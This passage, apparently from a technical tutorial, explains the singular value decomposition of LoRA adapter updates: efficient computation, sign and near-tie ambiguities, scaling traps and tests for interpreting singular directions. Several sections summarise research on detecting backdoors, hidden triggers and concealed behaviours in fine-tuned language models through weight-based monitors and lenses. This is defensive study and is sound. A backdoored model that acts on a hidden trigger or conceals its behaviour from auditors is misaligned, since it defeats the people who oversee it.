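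The number of multiplications grows in proportion to (d_out + d_in)r² + r³, which is about 525,000 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, ignoring constant factors. Forming BA instead takes 134 million, and the SVD of the full matrix then takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports that keeping only U, V and the strengths reduces the memory for analysing one adapter from several gibibytes to a few tens of mebibytes.

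In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) checked the algorithm against a direct SVD of the full matrix before using it to classify and retrieve adapters. Both calculations used 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits.

| Median over factor pairs, unless noted | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for direct SVD | 73.17 ms |
| Time for QR–SVD | 0.779 ms |
| Gap between the singular values | 3.13 × 10⁻⁶ |
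| Gap between the reconstructed updates | 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Smallest cosine between the output subspaces (mean) | 0.999946 |
| Smallest cosine between the input subspaces (mean) | 0.999955 |

The QR–SVD was about 94 times faster. Based on the operation counts, the speedup should be much larger, but fixed overheads probably account for most of the running time in such a small job. A cosine of 0.99995 corresponds to an angle of about 0.6°, so the subspaces agreed less closely than the singular values did, probably because rounding errors disturb the weakest directions most.

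### The running example by hand

The first column of B is (2, 1, 0), with length √5 = 2.236. Dividing by the length gives the first column of Q_B, (0.894, 0.447, 0). The second column of B, (1, 2, 0), has a component of 1.789 along this direction. Subtracting that component leaves (−0.6, 1.2, 0), which has length 1.342 and gives the second column of Q_B, (−0.447, 0.894, 0). The rows of A are already orthonormal, so Q_A = Aᵀ and R_A is the identity. The core is therefore

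```
M = R_B = | 2.236  1.789 |     MᵀM = | 5  4 |
          | 0      1.342 |           | 4  5 |
```

MᵀM has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the singular values of M are 3 and 1. The eigenvectors, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, are the columns of V̂. Dividing Mv̂ by the matching singular value gives the columns of Û, (0.949, 0.316) and (0.316, −0.949). Step 4 then gives

v₁ = u₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and v₂ = u₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2.

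These are the sum and difference terms from the first section, not the "input 1" and "input 2" we would get by reading the stored rows of A on their own.

The sheared factors have a different core:

```
M' = | 0.316  2.846 |
     |-0.949  0.949 |
```

Its singular values are again 3 and 1, and mapping its singular vectors back gives the same four directions. When the factors have full rank, changing the basis only rotates or reflects the columns of Q_B and Q_A, and step 4 undoes this. M depends on the factorization, so its entries are no easier to interpret than those of A.

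This Python function carries out the algorithm. It also fixes the signs and drops strengths that are numerically zero, using rules explained below.

```
import numpy as np

def update_svd(B, A, scale=1.0):
    B, A = B.astype(np.float64), A.astype(np.float64)
    QB, RB = np.linalg.qr(B)
    QA, RA = np.linalg.qr(A.T)
    Uc, s, Vct = np.linalg.svd(RB @ RA.T)
    U, V = QB @ Uc, QA @ Vct.T
    size = np.abs(U)
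    top = (size > 0.999 * size.max(axis=0)).argmax(axis=0)
    sign = np.sign(U[top, np.arange(U.shape[1])])
    tol = s[0] * max(B.shape[0], A.shape[1]) * np.finfo(float).eps
    keep = s > tol
    return (U * sign)[:, keep], scale * s[keep], (V * sign)[:, keep]
```

### Signs

Replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the term σuvᵀ unchanged, so the SVD does not determine the sign of a pair of singular vectors. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.linalg.svd*, different hardware and software may therefore return different singular vectors. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four pairs. One of the routines has a random component, so its signs can also change between runs.

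The two signs must change together, because flipping only v reverses what the adapter does. *Learning on LoRAs* points out that negating one factor can ruin the fine-tuned model while leaving every singular value the same, so the singular values can't be used to detect the error.

A common convention flips the signs of u and v together, if needed, so that the entry of u with the largest absolute value is positive. Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer copied this rule from the machine-learning library scikit-learn into their library, TensorLy. In the running example, the two non-zero entries of u₂ have the same absolute value, so rounding could decide which one the rule makes positive. The code above therefore chooses the sign using the first entry whose absolute value is within 0.1% of the largest.

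Bro and colleagues call the largest-entry rule ad hoc because it makes the sign reproducible but not meaningful. They propose pointing each singular vector in the same direction as most of the data it represents. For a LoRA update, the inner product of u with column j of ΔW is σ times entry j of v, so their rule needs only the entries of u and v. For each vector, it computes the sum of the squared positive entries minus the sum of the squared negative entries. It then chooses the pair's sign so that the difference with the larger absolute value is positive. Both differences are zero for the example's second pair, so this rule does not determine its sign either.

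Either rule works for keeping records, but an interpretation should apply equally well to both choices of sign, because "adds u when the input points along v" and "subtracts u when the input points against v" describe the same term.

### Equal and nearly equal strengths

If two strengths are equal, their directions are no longer unique. With σ₁ = σ₂ = σ, the two terms add up to σ[u₁ u₂][v₁ v₂]ᵀ, which doesn't change if both brackets are multiplied on the right by the same 2 × 2 rotation. For example, an update that doubles inputs 1 and 2 can be written with one term for each input, or with one for their sum and one for their difference. In general, k equal strengths allow any rotation or reflection of their k directions, so some of the gauge freedom remains after the SVD.

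Exact ties are rare in trained adapters, but near ties cause almost the same trouble. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives an example that fits the 3 × 3 format used here:

```
before: | 1.01  0     0 |     after: | 1     0.01  0 |
        | 0     0.99  0 |            | 0.01  1     0 |
        | 0     0     0 |            | 0     0     0 |
```

No entry changes by more than 0.01, and both matrices have singular values 1.01 and 0.99. Yet the leading direction turns 45°, from (1, 0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71, 0). Someone interpreting each direction individually would report "input 1" and "input 2" before the change, and "sum" and "difference" after it. The two directions span the same plane before and after.

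Wedin's theorem of 1972 limits how far the directions can turn. (The better-known Davis–Kahan theorem does the same for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices.) Suppose the update changes by a matrix E whose largest singular value is ε, and let θ be the largest principal angle between the spaces spanned by the k leading directions before and after. If ε is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁, then

sin θ ≤ ε / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ε).

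The bound holds for both input and output directions. In the example above, ε is 0.014 and the gap is 0.02, so the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the angle.

The bound can also be quite tight. In *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) use a symmetric matrix with the same strengths as the running example, 3 and 1. In their example, a change with ε = 0.2 turns the matrix's directions by an angle with sine 0.1, about 6°, and Wedin's bound on that sine is 0.2/(2 − 0.2) ≈ 0.11. With strengths 1.01 and 0.99, a change one hundredth as large would turn the directions just as far.

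The bound shows which directions to report individually. Suppose that a rank-4 update has strengths 3, 1.02, 1 and 0.2, and that changes with ε up to 0.05 are plausible.

| Leading directions | Gap to the next strength | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.98 | 1.5° |
| First two | 0.02 | No limit |
| First three | 0.8 | 3.8° |
| All four | 0.2 | 19.5° |

The first direction is stable enough to report by itself. The second and third should be reported together as a plane, since any mixture of them would describe the update almost as well. The fourth is unstable because its strength is close to zero, the strength of every input direction that the update ignores. A direction in the middle of the list is stable only if there is a gap between its strength and those on both sides. Yu and colleagues give a bound for single directions that uses the smaller of the two gaps between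 squared strengths.

A group of directions can be reported as the projector V_gV_gᵀ, where the columns of V_g are the group's input directions. This projector is the same for every choice of basis within the group. The output directions can be reported the same way. The projector onto the entire row space does not require an SVD. *NP-LoRA* (2025), a method for merging subject and style adapters for image generators, uses Q_AQ_Aᵀ, which is the same projector when both factors have full rank.

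What counts as a plausible change depends on the claim. For a claim about one file, only rounding in the calculation matters. For a claim about what the data taught the model, the relevant change is the difference between two training runs. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the scales, this difference is also a low-rank product:

s₁B₁A₁ − s₂B₂A₂ = [s₁B₁, −s₂B₂] × (A₁ stacked on A₂).

Applying the QR–SVD to the stacked factors gives ε as the largest singular value. If ε exceeds the gap, Wedin's theorem does not guarantee that the second run would have the same directions.

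### Dropping negligible strengths

Rounding usually turns a strength that should be zero into a tiny positive number, with directions that mean nothing. NumPy treats singular values below

σ₁ × max(d_out, d_in) × eps

as zero, where eps is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can hold. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the cutoff is about 0.0005σ₁ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻¹²σ₁ in 64-bit arithmetic, which is a good reason to use 64 bits.

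This cutoff suits a description of the stored adapter. Many files use the 16-bit format bfloat16, which rounds each number by up to about 0.4%, so studying the factors as they were before rounding requires a higher cutoff. NumPy's documentation recommends one close to the uncertainty in the data. Rounding every entry by a relative error of at most η changes BA by no more than about 2η‖A‖‖B‖, so strengths below this limit may come from rounding alone. The limit depends on the factorization because rounding acts on the stored numbers.

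Strengths well above these cutoffs may still be too small to be worth reporting. A reasonable rule is to keep the fewest terms that account for a chosen share, such as 99%, of the sum of squared strengths, without splitting a group of nearly equal strengths. In the running example, the first term accounts for 90% of the sum, so a 99% threshold keeps both terms.

### Traps in adapter files

The scale is easy to get wrong. According to Hugging Face's LoRA guide, rank-stabilized LoRA uses α/√r instead of α/r. At rank 64, confusing the two makes every strength wrong by a factor of eight. Hugging Face's PEFT library records the choice in the adapter's configuration file, which can also set a different α or rank for particular matrices. Someone who edits the strengths and writes new factors also risks applying the scale twice. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) avoids this by leaving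 the scale out of the new factors and keeping the configuration unchanged. It then checks the result after saving and reloading the file.

Libraries also arrange the factors differently, and according to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, no generally agreed format exists. PEFT's ordinary linear layers use the arrangement described here, with A as r × d_in and B as d_out × r. *Learning on LoRAs* writes the update as UVᵀ, where U and V are the factors, not singular vectors, so its V is the transpose of A. The paper also swaps the letters for convolution layers, so C_B reduces the number of channels and C_A increases it again.

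When d_in = d_out, the shapes of transposed factors look perfectly normal. The algorithm then returns the correct strengths but exchanges the input and output directions. To catch this, pass a random x through the library's own adapter code and compare the output with UΣVᵀx, including the scale. (The running example could not reveal the mistake, because its update is symmetric.)

In some variants, the weight change is not just a multiple of BA. DoRA adds a trainable magnitude, usually one for each output. With s for the scale, the adapted matrix is D(W₀ + sBA), where the diagonal matrix D sets the length of each row to its magnitude. The weight change is then

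(D − I)W₀ + sDBA,

and the first term can have full rank. If B stayed at zero while training doubled the first magnitude, the change would equal the first row of W₀, but the QR–SVD of BA would find nothing. For DoRA, it is therefore necessary to form the complete weight change from W₀ and decompose that. A change of basis still has no effect, since A and B enter only through their product.

PiSSA and OLoRA start with a non-zero BA and adjust the frozen weights to compensate, so the final BA includes more than the change due to training. In PiSSA, the starting factors come from the strongest singular terms of W₀, so the final BA may mostly reflect the pretrained model. The change due to training is s(BA − B₀A₀), where B₀ and A₀ are the starting factors. Its rank can reach 2r, and its SVD can be computed by stacking the factors, as in the comparison of two training runs above.

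An adapter file usually covers many weight matrices, and each one needs its own decomposition. A 32-layer model with adapters on the query and value matrices needs 64 decompositions, which would take about 50 ms at the speed Han, Neri and colleagues measured. Each decomposition ranks directions by strength only within its own matrix, so the first direction in one layer need not be related to the first in the next.

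## Judging what the singular directions mean

All equivalent factor pairs give the same singular directions, which makes these directions good candidates for interpretation. Other directions in an adapter may also be worth interpreting, and a direction can be well defined without meaning anything in particular.

### Are the singular directions the only candidates?

The singular directions are invariant and, apart from signs and tied strengths, unique. *W2T* (Han et al.) therefore treats the SVD as the canonical object of a LoRA update. The leading input direction also has a clear geometric meaning, since v₁ produces the longest output of any input of length one.

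But other descriptions of the update are just as well defined. For example, take the first r linearly independent columns of ΔW as B, and solve for A. (This A is the reduced row echelon form of ΔW without its zero rows.) Every update has exactly one such pair, with no free signs and no trouble when two strengths are equal. For the running example, it is

```
B = | 2  1 |     A = | 1  0  0 |
    | 1  2 |         | 0  1  0 |
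    | 0  0 |
```

These are the factors we started with. They describe the update as separate responses to inputs 1 and 2, whereas the SVD describes it as responses to their sum and their difference. The echelon form is unique and invariant, but it would be a poor basis for interpretation because it depends on how the inputs are numbered. Uniqueness and invariance therefore can't be enough to single out the SVD.

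The SVD is the only description in which the input directions are perpendicular to each other and the output directions are too, assuming the strengths differ. Treating the singular directions as the only candidates for what the adapter learned therefore assumes that the learned directions are perpendicular on both the input and output sides.

The row space, the column space and the set of outputs ΔWx on real inputs are all invariant, and none of them requires choosing individual directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the vectors that LoRA adapters add at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the tasks it plots, almost every pair of these vectors has a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapters were adding multiples of a single vector. That vector need not be u₁, because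 if all the inputs share a large common part m, the outputs are all close to ΔWm, which can point anywhere in the column space.

One can also learn features from the outputs ΔWx, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It could find more than r directions, which need not be perpendicular. The dictionary does not depend on R, but it does depend on the texts and on the autoencoder's random initialization.

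### Why a singular direction need not be a learned feature

Suppose that training taught the adapter in the running example to write (2, 1, 0) when input 1 is active and (1, 2, 0) when input 2 is active. The outputs of these two skills have a cosine of 0.8, but the SVD always returns orthogonal output directions. It therefore returns a blend of the two skills, with strength 3, and a contrast between them, with strength 1, neither of which is a skill that the adapter learned.

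Keeping only the stronger term makes inputs 1 and 2 produce the same output, (1.5, 1.5, 0). The truncated update keeps 90% of the squared strength but no longer distinguishes the two skills.

This matters for a simple auditing method in which auditors keep only the first singular term of every update, then ask the truncated model about its hidden behaviour. They hope the first term carries that behaviour and weaker terms carry the later training to conceal it. However, nothing in theory makes gradient descent store two behaviours in separate singular terms. The truncated model might still reveal the behaviour, but its answers are only leads to check against the full model.

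We can work out when the SVD would separate two behaviours. In full fine-tuning, each training token adds a term gxᵀ to the update, where x is the input to the layer and g is a vector in its output space. In an appendix, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that training on a single fixed input x therefore gives a rank-one update with x as its input direction. With two such inputs, the update is

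ΔW = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ.

These two terms are the singular terms only if x₁ is perpendicular to x₂ and g₁ to g₂. A strange trigger phrase that appears in no other training text might come close to meeting these conditions, but two skills taught with similar prompts probably would not. In the running example, the inputs are perpendicular but the outputs aren't.

An update also has at most r singular terms, however many things the adapter learned. Rank-one adapters are the extreme case, with only one direction, which is fixed up to scale and sign. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that this direction has to represent everything the adapter learned, so it responds to several unrelated things.

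The order of the singular terms can also be misleading, because strength measures the length of an output, not its effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose outputs 1 and 2 of the running example are the scores of two tokens the model must choose between. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The first term adds the same amount to both, so it does not affect the choice. The second term has only 10% of the squared strength but produces the entire effect on the choice.

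*Spectral Surgery* (2026) ranks terms by their effect on the loss instead. With G for the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW, the loss changes with the strength σₖ at the rate

gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ.

The method averages the absolute value of gₖ over a small set of examples. In the two-token example, g₁ is always zero, and g₂ is zero only if inputs 1 and 2 are equal or the loss no longer depends on the scores. The ranking now depends on the choice of examples, which is appropriate for judging what a term does for a particular task.

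### How the scaling of the inputs changes the directions

The SVD of ΔW treats every input direction as equally likely. Real inputs to a layer vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction can have a large σ and rarely matter.

To account for this, let C be the average of xxᵀ over real inputs x. The average squared length of the adapter's output is then tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), and the SVD of ΔW C^(1/2) gives the output directions that contribute most to it. If C is the identity, this is the ordinary SVD of ΔW.

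Now suppose that input 1 in the running example typically varies ten times as much as input 2. With input 3 on the same scale as input 2, C has 100, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and

```
ΔW C^(1/2) = | 20  1  0 |
             | 10  2  0 |
             |  0  0  0 |
```

Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives a matrix with rows (401, 202, 0), (202, 104, 0) and (0, 0, 0), whose non-zero eigenvalues are 503.2 and 1.8. Their eigenvectors are the new output directions.

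| | Inputs 1 and 2 vary equally | Input 1 varies ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| First output direction | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0.89, 0.45, 0) |
| Second output direction | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | (0.45, −0.89, 0) |
| First direction's share of the squared output | 90% | 99.6% |

The first direction was a blend of both skills and is now close to (2, 1, 0), the output for input 1 alone. ΔW hasn't changed, but someone reading the first direction would now describe a different adapter.

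The same change can happen without any new data. Many transformers multiply each input coordinate of a weight matrix by a learned gain. We can move these gains into the matrix without changing the model's outputs, and researchers often do so to simplify their analysis. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the update ΔW becomes ΔW D. With a gain of 10 on input 1 and gains of 1 on the others, the leading output direction changes from (0.71, 0.71, 0) to (0.89, 0.45, 0). So singular directions stay the same under the second section's test, which changes only the basis inside the adapter, but they can change when we rewrite the surrounding network in an equivalent way.

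Using real inputs solves this problem for the output directions, because ΔWx is the same wherever the gain is applied. The following function takes a matrix X with one input per column and never forms ΔW.

```
def output_svd(B, A, X, scale=1.0):
    QB, RB = np.linalg.qr(B)
    U, s, _ = np.linalg.svd(RB @ (A @ X), full_matrices=False)
    return QB @ U, scale * s / np.sqrt(X.shape[1])
```

This calculation returns the output directions and the typical size of the output along each. With the inputs (10, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as the columns of X, it gives the directions in the right-hand column of the table. It uses the bottleneck activations AX, but the result doesn't depend on the factorization because R cancels when B multiplies AX.

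*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does something similar for whole layers. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text, subtracts the average difference, and takes the SVD of the result, using up to 2,000 tokens. These differences include the effects of changes in earlier layers, whereas ΔWx isolates one matrix. Subtracting the average also removes most of an adapter's effect before the SVD if the adapter adds nearly the same vector to every token.

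### Detecting behaviours with singular vectors

Despite these problems, singular directions can be useful. Zhong and Raghunathan used them to catch backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and took the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. They ran the model on ordinary chats and recorded the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. Their monitor flags any later input that produces a cosine outside these ranges.

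Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, including five LoRA models. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts containing the trigger and under 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 67% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "OpenAI" that were also common in the ordinary chats. In three models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of responses to questions about that topic.

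A monitor that tracks 40 directions in each layer can work well even if no single direction has a clear meaning. A direction's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

Zhong and Raghunathan also took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model. They used narrower ranges, which raised the false-positive rate to about 10%. This still caught every prompt containing the trigger in two of five models, but it caught only 6%, 7% and 41% in the other three, where the original method had caught at least 98%. The update's directions therefore seem to matter in those three models. In the other two, the trigger may be so unusual that many sets of directions would expose it.

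Interventions provide stronger evidence. When the monitor flagged a direction, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the part of the activations along it. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, this recovered 77% of the lost points on a biology test and left general knowledge almost unchanged. It worked less well on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which recovered the name of the series but attributed it to R. L. Stine. The intervention also removes whatever the base model contributed along that direction, so it isn't the same as deleting a term from ΔW.

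In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) asked whether the SVD also reveals the purpose of the training. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were ordinary adapters. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The preferences in these pairs were reversed to make the model less harmless or less helpful. Ten were made by writing activation differences directly into the factors, and four were left over from a pilot study. A classifier used the sizes of the singular values, the shape of their distribution, and the cosines between an adapter's singular vectors and those of an average ordinary adapter.

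The classifier perfectly separated every pair of groups tested, but the test sets were tiny. The hardest comparison, less harmless against less helpful, had only five test adapters. With three of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. All the DPO adapters also shared one random seed, which can itself affect the directions.

Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to adapters made from activation differences, and it rated each of these as less altered than every DPO adapter. The activation-difference adapters produced incoherent text, so we don't know how well the classifier would work on functioning adapters made by a method other than DPO.

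Bao and colleagues tested the same ideas with stricter controls. They trained pairs of adapters on the same harmful prompts, in the same order and with the same seed, so that only the target answers differed. One adapter in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. Each score below is again the probability that a harmful adapter ranks above a harmless one.

| Method | Same prompts, different answers | New prompts and tasks |
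|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors, adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Spectral features, adapted from Paul | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Norm of the update | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Inner products with reference adapters | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two SVD-based methods did worse than the norm, which is a single number. This suggests that the update as a whole contains a good deal of information about the training objective that is hard to recover from these summaries of its SVD. It doesn't contradict the backdoor results, because Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor looks for unusual inputs while the model runs, whereas Bao and colleagues adapted it to classify adapter files. They also applied it to the query and value matrices, which don't write to the residual stream.

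Paul also compared singular vectors with linear probes, which find the direction in a model's activations that best separates two objectives. The largest cosine between a probe and a singular vector was about 0.098, which Paul interprets as evidence that weights and activations carry independent signals. The comparison can't really support this, because it used the output directions of the query and value matrices, which lie in the space of queries and values, while the probe directions lie in the space of hidden states. Using the input directions would have been closer to a like-for-like comparison.

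### Reading singular directions as words

The most direct way to interpret an output direction is the logit lens, which multiplies the direction by the output embedding to list the tokens it promotes. The list for a singular direction doesn't depend on R, unlike the lists for columns of B.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From LoRA to Language*, using adapters whose hidden rules they knew. They trained three adapters for the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One learned only to play. The second also learned to type "inventory" just before the winning action, and the third to type "look" after first picking something up. The two adapters with rules followed them in 87% and 85% of test games.

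The logit lens found the words "inventory" and "look", but it also found them, along with most of the game's other commands, in the adapter that had learned neither rule. For every adapter, most command words came first in some list. Two matrices in each of 28 layers, with 16 directions per matrix and two signs per direction, would give up to 1,792 lists, so someone who already knows the answer will probably find it in one of them.

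Activations gave a more specific result. Swadha and colleagues averaged the difference between the adapted and original models' hidden states over 200 game states, then subtracted the three adapters' mean difference. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the inventory rule and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. At layer 24, "look" ranked first for its adapter and 222nd and 4,400th for the others. They chose the layers after seeing the results, so the first places are less impressive, but the gaps between adapters are large.

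Reading the weights worked better in another experiment, where Swadha and colleagues used adapters that a separate network had generated from documents describing particular skills. The updates for different skills were very similar (average cosine 0.88), so the researchers subtracted the average update before taking the SVD. Of the 40 strongest words for each adapter, 73% appeared in its own document and 11% in other test documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%. Singular directions can therefore identify an adapter's subject, at least when its training stored a document, and subtracting what the adapters have in common helps a great deal.

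Whether a direction looks meaningful also depends on the decoder. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares it with the J++-lens, which estimates how the later layers transform a direction on average. The paper applies both to singular vectors of the weight changes in backdoored versions of the language model Qwen3.5-4B. The J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and put such a word among the first ten tokens in 11 of them. An unreadable list from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no meaning. However, scoring the lenses this way requires knowing the word in advance, and a real auditor wouldn't know it.

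Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls ruled out two apparent successes. Words of refusal had seemed to reveal a LoRA backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, but the control showed they did not. A method that reads input directions had ranked the trigger first or second in some models, but it ranked it just as high in their controls. The method had correctly identified a phrase the model learned to detect, whether or not that phrase triggered harmful behavior.

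Examples can be as misleading as word lists. Zhong and Raghunathan describe one direction in Llama 3.1 8B whose most extreme example was a Chinese political essay. Of ten examples sampled from the extreme end, two were political, and most of the rest were about programming or translation. A reader who saw only the essay would have called it a political direction.

### Testing an interpretation

Every non-zero matrix has a strongest singular term, so finding one is not evidence that it means anything. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about an SVD of activation directions from several benchmarks, and treats the leading direction only as a candidate for further tests. Finding that a few strengths dominate is not much better evidence. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports the stable rank,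 which is low when a few strengths dominate, for the difference between two model checkpoints it considers unrelated. It was 0.077 of the maximum, nearly the same as the 0.080 of a real fine-tuning update and far below the 0.336 of random noise.

Suppose someone claims that the first singular term in layer 20 makes a model write in legal language. Five tests could show that the claim is wrong or too strong.

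| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Control adapter trained on other data | Its first term produces the same legal words |
| Several random seeds | The direction appears in only one run |
| Random directions from the same subspace | They produce legal words about as often |
| Removing the term, and keeping it alone | Legal language survives removal, or the term alone has no effect |
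| Activations on real inputs | The term is most active on unrelated text, or adds little to the output |

The control should be as similar as possible to the adapter under study. For a claim about legal language, it could use the same prompts with plain answers, the same rank and the same number of steps. A completely different dataset would leave too many other explanations. The search should also be the same, so if the researcher tried every layer and both signs on the adapter, they should do so on the control. In work by Swadha and colleagues, a control changed the conclusion about a method that learned to translate an adapter's weights into a document. The method recovered 22.7% of the original instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so it was barely using the adapter.

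Varying the seed is necessary for any claim about what the model learned from the data. A direction learned from the data should be more similar between two seeds with the same data than between two datasets with the same seed. This test matters most for input directions, since the row space comes largely from the seed, but it is also necessary for output directions, which can be similar for reasons unrelated to the task. *Spectral Surgery* finds that in an adapter for the language model Qwen3-8B, the leading output direction of the attention output matrix is nearly the same across layers. Directions with nearly equal strengths are again best compared as a group.

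Multiplying Q_B from the QR–SVD algorithm by a vector of r normally distributed random numbers, then scaling the result to length one, gives a random output direction in the column space. Such a direction is a fairer baseline than one from the whole output space. At rank 8, its typical cosine with u₁ is 0.35, compared with 0.016 for a random direction among 4,096 outputs, so it may well promote some of the same words. If random directions from the column space do as well as u₁, the evidence supports a claim about the column space but not about u₁ in particular.

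Removal replaces ΔW with ΔW − σuvᵀ to test whether the model needs the term for the behaviour. Isolation uses σuvᵀ alone to test whether the term is enough to produce it. Both tests should include unrelated tasks, because removing a strong term might simply damage the model. A baseline for removal is to subtract ΔWqqᵀ, where q is a random unit vector in the row space of ΔW, which deletes the response to q. The first singular term is the largest matrix that can be removed this way, so the comparison should also report the norms of the removed matrices. In the running example, deleting the response to input 1 removes a matrix of norm 2.24, while deleting the first singular term removes one of norm 3.

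A term may have little effect by itself because many layers contribute to the same behavior. Swadha and colleagues kept only parts of the "inventory" adapter and counted how often the model won while following the rule. With the full adapter, it did so in 90% of 60 games. With only the adapter's first nine layers it never did, with only the middle ten it did in 52%, and with only the last nine in 48%. Keeping only the updates to the MLP matrices in all layers gave 92%, and keeping only those to the attention matrices gave 7%. It is therefore worth removing related terms from several layers together before concluding that none of them matters.

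For real inputs, the singular directions have a convenient property. Because the output directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the adapter's output splits exactly into one part per term:

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ·x)².

Averaging each part over many tokens shows how much the term contributes in practice. Sorting the tokens by v·x and reading the surrounding text can show what activates it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) displays adapter directions this way, including one that responds to the word "Wait" and another that responds to single-letter variables in mathematics. The paper says it selected these examples for being interpretable. A fair sample would include moderate activations as well as the highest, and activations of both signs.

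Ordinary text may not activate the relevant term. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoors with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The penalty pushed the words that reveal the backdoor far down the lists from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text, but had little effect on the singular vectors of the weight change read through the J++-lens. If a direction passes the other tests and seems inactive on ordinary text, the next step is to try inputs whose activations point along v, since one of them may contain the trigger.

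## Comparing, classifying and averaging many adapters

The last two sections analysed one adapter at a time, but people also merge adapters, search libraries of them and train classifiers on thousands of adapter files. These tasks involve factors from separate training runs, each with its own R, so a method that operates on the factors can give different results for the same models.

### Averaging an adapter with an equivalent copy

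The simplest way to merge two adapters is to average their A matrices and average their B matrices. If both adapters have the same update, the merged adapter should have it too. Suppose the second factor pair is (BR, R⁻¹A). The averaged factors then have the product

½(B + BR) · ½(A + R⁻¹A) = BMA, with M = ¼(2I + R + R⁻¹),

so for full-rank factors the merge is correct only if M is the identity. The table applies this to the running example, whose update has strengths 3 and 1.

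| Second copy | M | Strengths after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | I | 3 and 1 |
| Both signs flipped | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Sign of unit 1 flipped | Rows (0, 0), (0, 1) | 2.24 and 0 |
| Units swapped | Every entry ½ | 3 and 0 |
| B ten times larger, A ten times smaller | 3.03 I | 9.08 and 3.03 |
| Rotation by 45° | 0.85 I | 2.56 and 0.85 |
| Shear | I | 3 and 1 |

Averaging the two updates would give strengths 3 and 1 in every row.

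If both signs are flipped, the factors cancel when averaged and the merged update is zero. If the units are swapped, the merged update is the same matrix as in the LoRA-LEGO example, which responds to the sum of inputs 1 and 2 but not to their difference. The original and sheared factors merged perfectly in the third section because R and R⁻¹ add up to 2I. At higher ranks, a random rotation gives M diagonal entries that average ½, so the merge loses roughly half of the update.

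*TwistedMerge* (2026) ran this kind of test on trained adapters, replacing their factors with equivalent ones before merging. Averaging the factors directly gave different merged updates, while a method based on the SVD of the full update was stable. The models had only one adapted layer and a classifier, so the test shows that the problem occurs with trained factors but not how much it would affect a language model.

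### Cross terms between different adapters

When the updates differ, factor averaging has a second problem, the cross terms that came up with LoRA-LEGO's added units. For whole adapters, the averaged factors have the product

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms are cross terms, which connect what one adapter reads to what the other writes. Each update also has only half the weight it has in the true average, ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂). Refactoring the first adapter with R changes only the cross terms, which become B₁RA₂ and B₂R⁻¹A₁.

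Subtracting the true average from the merged update leaves an error of

−¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

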